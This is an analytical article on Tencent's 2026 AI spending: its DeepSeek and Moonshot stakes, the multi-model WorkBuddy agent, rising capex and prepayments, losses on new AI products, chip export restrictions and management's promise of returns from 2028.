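Tencent has invested in some of Hunyuan's strongest Chinese competitors. It holds stakes in Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, according to Deng (2026) in *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round in June 2026 and another 10 billion into the second that autumn. The two DeepSeek investments together equal about a quarter of Tencent's 2025 capex.

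Tencent's investment in DeepSeek gives it very little control. At the second round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, 10 billion yuan buys only about 1.6% of the company, and Tencent has no voting rights from either round. First-round investors, including Tencent, also agreed not to sell for five years, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Tencent will share in the gains if DeepSeek beats Hunyuan, but it can't make DeepSeek keep its models open.

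### Competition inside WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy takes the dual strategy further than Yuanbao did. On the March call, management said that users of such agents could choose any model from an expensive, powerful one to a cheap, moderate one. Tencent wanted Hunyuan to be a leading choice but not the only one, according to Dolphin Research's condensed record. On the 12 August call, management described WorkBuddy as a coordinator that combines different models and weighs quality against cost for each task. Hunyuan could become its main model if it performed best on real work, 李 (2026) reported in *腾讯电话会*.

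This arrangement is good for customers and puts useful pressure on Hunyuan's developers. If Hunyuan does a task badly, the user can switch to another model without leaving Tencent. Similarly, Tencent's cloud business sells access to GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax-M3 as well as Hunyuan through its TokenHub service. Shared billing makes it easier to switch between them.

By early November WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, who used over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Tencent believes WorkBuddy is China's largest AI app by token use. The average is around 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read, because an agent also processes documents and its own intermediate steps. Token use is therefore a better measure of how much computing an app needs than of how many people it reaches.

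Hunyuan's share of WorkBuddy's tokens would be the best measure of whether the model is winning there, but Tencent's launch figures measure growth. When Hy4 launched in WorkBuddy, many users reached their limits on the first day and Tencent increased capacity tenfold. First-day use of Hy4 flash was ten times that of the Hy4 preview, according to IT168. Some of that increase may reflect WorkBuddy's growth since August.

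Hunyuan also has an advantage because Tencent runs the app and gives its own models priority for computing power. Hy4 flash faced a fairer test on OpenRouter, a service where developers choose among many companies' models, and it topped the daily ranking on its release. The result is encouraging for Tencent, though many developers may only have been trying the model out then.

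## The spending surge of 2026 and the promised return from 2028

Tencent spent far more on AI in 2026 than in 2025 because of better models and a popular office agent. Lau had warned investors of the increase on the call of 18 March, when he said Tencent had spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025, including 7 billion in the last quarter. He expected to "more than double" the investment in these and other new AI products in 2026. The 18 billion excluded spending on AI for existing businesses, such as ad targeting, and on the GPUs Tencent rents to cloud customers.

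Lau planned to pay for this with growing profits from the core businesses. Tencent would also buy back fewer shares than in 2025, though it would raise its dividend by 18%. The remark about buybacks appears under Mitchell's name in the transcript of Tencent's call, but it comes in the middle of Lo's financial report and is almost certainly Lo's.

Tencent's shares closed 6.8% lower the next day, according to *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (Zheng, 2026). In *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*, Lin (2026) thought the core businesses could afford the plan, but saw no proof yet that the new products could earn profits on the scale of games, ads or payments.

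### Investment or running cost

Lau asked investors to judge the spending separately from the profits of existing businesses, because it was "conceptually similar to investment in affiliates or to CapEx". He cited Tencent Cloud as a precedent. The business entered the market late, lost money for years, broke even in 2024 and made an adjusted operating profit of 5 billion yuan in 2025. Lau described its early losses as a fixed sum that Tencent had to spend to build a good business.

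This is partly right. Training a model is a large cost that comes before any revenue, like building a data centre. But a data centre lasts for many years, while Tencent replaced Hy3 with Hy4 after four months. Answering free users' questions isn't much like an investment because, as Lau pointed out in 2023, Tencent has to pay again for every question.

Some of the money has also gone into Yuanbao. In November 2026 Lau admitted that the app had missed its targets and that Tencent had sharply cut its spending on it, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线* (2026). If Tencent had treated Yuanbao as an investment on its balance sheet, it would probably have had to write part of it off.

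### Capex, prepayments and net debt

Tencent's capex rose in every quarter of 2026. It reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, and 166.2 billion over the first nine months, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Third-quarter capex was up 527% from a year earlier, though spending was then at its low point in the 2025 chip shortage.

| Billion yuan | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
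|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 16.3% | 25.8% | 39.3% |
| Capex payments | 37.0 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| Free cash flow | 56.7 | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Net cash at end of quarter | 146.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |
| Non-IFRS operating profit | 75.6 | 75.6 | 68.1 |
| The same, without new AI products | 84.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The capex, net cash and operating profit figures come from Tencent's second-quarter *Announcement of the Results* (2026) and its November filing.

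Free cash flow fell much further than capex payments alone would explain. In the third quarter, Tencent's operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capex, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases, so its free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion.

Operating cash flow was so low because Tencent had paid in advance for a lot of computing capacity. Tencent said free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan without these prepayments. The gap between that and reported free cash flow implies that it prepaid about 86 billion yuan in three months, more than it paid for capex. The same calculation for the second quarter, when free cash flow without prepayments was 37.6 billion, gives prepayments of about 51 billion.

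Tencent's adjusted figure is useful because it shows that games, ads and payments still bring in plenty of cash. It is a poor measure of what AI costs because it leaves out the largest AI payment of the quarter. Tencent made that payment in advance, but it has still spent the money.

Tencent said the prepayments would support Hunyuan, WorkBuddy, AI features in other products and demand from cloud customers. Some of the capacity may be for use well into the future. Tencent's long-term "prepayments, deposits and other assets" rose from 24.5 billion yuan to 91.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the balance sheet it published in August (Tencent, 2026).

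Tencent went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash in March to 13.7 billion of net debt in September. Besides AI, the annual dividend and share buybacks contributed to the fall, using roughly 55 billion yuan in the second quarter, several times the free cash flow deficit. But in the third quarter, Tencent's net cash position fell by 72 billion yuan, almost the same amount as the free cash flow deficit.

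The debt itself is no danger to Tencent. At the end of June the company had 511 billion yuan in cash and deposits, before subtracting debt, and shares in listed companies worth another 487 billion yuan. But it couldn't run a deficit like the third quarter's for several years without borrowing heavily, selling investments or paying its shareholders less.

### Profit with and without new AI products

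Tencent began reporting operating profit without new AI products so that investors could see how the older businesses were doing. By August these products were mainly Hunyuan, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the coding tool CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, an AI agent that Tencent was testing inside WeChat. The adjusted figure leaves out both their revenue and their costs, so the difference between operating profit with and without them is roughly what they lose.

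That gap was 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, 10.5 billion in the second and 15.2 billion in the third. The nine-month total of 34.5 billion is already nearly twice the 18 billion Tencent spent in 2025, though the 2025 figure covers only Hunyuan and Yuanbao. Another quarter like the third would bring the total to almost 50 billion.

In March, Kenneth Fong of UBS asked about Tencent's expectation that profit growth in existing businesses would more than cover the extra AI investment. Mitchell replied that revenue might grow faster than profit in 2026 and that Tencent would be "very comfortable" with that.

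Readers can check that expectation using the growth rates Tencent published. In the second quarter, profit excluding new AI products rose by about 14 billion yuan from a year earlier, easily covering the increase of about 7 billion in those products' losses. In the third quarter, that profit rose by only about 6 billion from a year earlier while the losses grew by nearly 11 billion, so Tencent's non-IFRS operating profit fell 6% even though revenue rose 8%.

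Tencent's adjusted profit of 83.3 billion yuan still reflects the cost of AI for ads and the cloud, so it isn't the company's profit without AI. The advertising business's gross margin fell from 57% to 52% in a year, which Tencent attributed to AI operating costs and content for its short-drama service. Advertising revenue still grew 19%, so the AI may well have been worth the money.

### Models, applications and rental

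Lau explained on the August call how the spending was supposed to pay off. Tencent would use new computing power first to train better models, then to run applications that sell the models' output, and would rent out whatever was left. He expected this order of priority to produce a very large and profitable AI business.

A better Hunyuan is meant to make WorkBuddy more useful, and WorkBuddy's users pay for tokens. Tencent earns more from a chip this way than from renting it out, because it also sells the model and the application. *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局* (黄, 2026) reports that Mitchell gave the same priorities for the coming months, with training larger Hunyuan models first, followed by inference for Hunyuan and the other models in WorkBuddy.

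WorkBuddy is the best evidence for the second step. In November Lau said its revenue over the previous seven days annualized to more than $500 million, over twice the revenue of Tencent's video-conferencing app. Its third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue. Tencent launched a business edition in June, and 60% of China's 100 largest companies had since become customers.

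WorkBuddy is free up to a limit, and heavier users pay for additional tokens. Lau said some of them were spending 40,000 yuan a month. Tencent priced Hy4 flash low to attract people who will later want the stronger Hy4. That could work, though some customers will find the cheaper model does everything they need.

Growth has been fast, but revenue is still small compared with the costs. At $500 million a year, WorkBuddy would bring in about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, while the new AI products together lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter. Users consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, so Tencent earns only about 1.4 US cents per million tokens, including the free ones. Management said in August that the gross margin on paying users was similar to Tencent Cloud's, and that free users pulled down the average. The business could become quite profitable if enough free users start paying.

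Cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter. Ma credited WorkBuddy and Tencent's decision to devote more computing power to renting out GPUs and selling access to models. This was a change from 2025, when Tencent kept scarce GPUs for its own use.

### The resale claim

Second-quarter capex was far above the 32.1 billion yuan that analysts had expected, and Lau tried to reassure them in August. He said that Tencent could resell some of the computing orders it had placed months earlier at a markup of over 30%. He added that Tencent would make a profit even if it only rented out computing power, so it always had a fallback.

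钛媒体's *腾讯528亿算力账*, a contributor's essay published the next day, made the good objection that the 30% was a one-time gain on reselling an order, caused by a shortage of chips available for immediate delivery. Investors can infer very little from it about the profit from renting out the same chips for years. New supply could remove the premium, and the essay put a GPU's best commercial period at only two and a half to three years.

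The essay also estimated what would happen if Hunyuan disappointed and Tencent switched to renting out the hardware after 18 months. If customers used half of the capacity, rent would cover about 60% of the annual depreciation, the share of the hardware's cost that Tencent charges against profit each year. If they used 80%, rent would cover nearly all of the depreciation, before the costs of electricity and staff.

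Renting out its chips is a good fallback for Tencent if Hunyuan falls behind while other companies' models thrive, because those companies will want chips. But if demand for AI turns out weaker than everyone expected, Tencent and its competitors will have spare chips at the same time, and rents will fall.

Lau also answered that Tencent could stop buying. He said most of the spending on training chips would come in 2026 and 2027, and investors shouldn't assume a similar amount every year after that. Tencent would adjust its spending on inference if returns were poor. The option to stop buying is probably better protection than rental, though it doesn't help with chips Tencent has already bought or capacity it has prepaid.

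### The late 2026 chip restrictions

In March, Mitchell expected plenty of new computing power in the second half of the year. Tencent was leasing capacity and buying more Chinese GPUs, as well as high-end imported ones, which were "becoming available again". By the November call, the supply of imported GPUs had become less certain. Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports Lau as saying that new restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they rented it or built their own data centres overseas.

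Lau expected this to slow training, and said Tencent's next model might take longer to release. *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) reports that an executive also said Hy4's number format made its training fairly efficient. That should help Tencent get more from the chips it has, but it may not be enough to prevent a delay.

A delay would hurt Lau's plan at its first step. Hy4 still trailed the best foreign models, and its successor needs to be much better. WorkBuddy could continue with other companies' models, but Tencent would then keep less of the revenue, and its Chinese suppliers face the same restrictions.

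The chip supply is better for inference. Mitchell said Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as Hy4 flash well and were producing tokens far faster than Tencent had expected a year earlier. Lau thought the Chinese supply chain could fully support inference, and that all Chinese AI companies would probably end up relying on it.

This is plausible, because a model as light as Hy4 flash doesn't demand much of a chip. But Mitchell was comparing against Tencent's own expectations, which could have been low. A better test would compare the cost of a million tokens on a Chinese chip and an Nvidia chip running the same model. Supply matters as much as speed, and the 钛媒体 essay cited reports in August that Tencent's WeChat AI team was struggling to get chips and that even Chinese ones were hard to deliver.

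The restrictions also make the chips Tencent already owns more valuable, since competitors can't easily buy the same ones. The effect on the 137 billion yuan that Tencent prepaid in two quarters is harder to judge. If part of that money was for advanced chips overseas, it depends on whether Tencent can still use them or get its money back.

### Why 2028

Mitchell told investors in November that Tencent's cash capex had peaked but would probably stay near that level through 2027, then decline. He expected prepayments to fall sooner because Tencent had secured long-term contracts, and said they might reverse in some quarters. Yicai's summary uses "cash capex" and "prepayments" almost interchangeably, but separating them this way seems the most sensible reading.

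Lau then gave three reasons to expect much better results from 2028. Tencent would have finished building reusable infrastructure, which he compared to a factory. Equipment, expensive in 2026 and 2027, would become much cheaper. And computing efficiency was doubling every year, so the same machines would train models faster and produce more tokens.

Free cash flow should improve in 2028 if Tencent cuts capital spending. At the third quarter's rate, capex payments come to about 260 billion yuan a year, so halving them would add about 130 billion yuan to free cash flow even if WorkBuddy gained no new users.

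Tencent might not buy less. According to the 钛媒体 essay, Goldman Sachs forecast in August that capex would rise from 210 billion yuan in 2026 to 245 billion in 2027 and 247 billion in 2028. The 2026 forecast already looks low, since it would leave only 44 billion for the last quarter.

Profit is much harder to improve, because Tencent spreads the cost of equipment over the years in which it uses it. Depreciation of property and equipment rose from 7.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.0 billion a year later. If Tencent added 65 billion yuan of capex a quarter until the end of 2027, it would have bought about 490 billion of assets in two years. If those assets last five years on average, depreciation on them would be about 98 billion in 2028, twice the current annual rate for all of Tencent's property and equipment. The prepaid capacity would add to its costs.

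Tencent would need a lot of new revenue to absorb that. Lau said successful AI products often grow tenfold, and tenfold growth would take WorkBuddy to about 33 billion yuan a year. That might be enough when combined with revenue from cloud rental and better ads, but WorkBuddy alone would fall far short.

Lau's other two reasons are less reassuring than they sound, because whatever Tencent bought in 2026 will lose value if equipment becomes much cheaper in 2028. If a server costs 100 yuan and lasts four years, Tencent would value it at 50 yuan in its accounts after two years. But if a new one then costs 60 yuan, the old one would be worth no more than about 30. Competitors who waited would have lower costs and could charge less for tokens or rent, and Lau's fallback would be worth less too.

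Efficiency gains from better software and models help old machines as well as new ones. Two doublings in efficiency would let Tencent produce four times as many tokens in 2028 with the same chips. But its competitors would make similar gains and probably pass much of the saving on to customers, so Tencent would benefit only if token use grew faster than prices fell. Token use has grown faster so far, which is why Tencent is buying so many chips 20 months after Mitchell said DeepSeek had reduced the need for them.

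In August Lau also predicted that phones and computers would eventually do much of the inference themselves. He thought this would help Tencent because users would share the cost of the hardware. It would also leave less work for the data centres Tencent is now filling, though Lau said devices weren't yet powerful, cheap or efficient enough.

Tencent has two good reasons to buy equipment now instead of following Ma's earlier light bulb argument for waiting, even if prices will be much lower in 2028. WorkBuddy's users want tokens now and may not return if Tencent runs short, and export rules may prevent Tencent from buying the best chips later at any price. Both reasons justify paying extra for chips it can use immediately. They are weaker reasons to prepay for capacity it won't use until 2028, when, by Lau's forecast, it could buy the equipment for much less.
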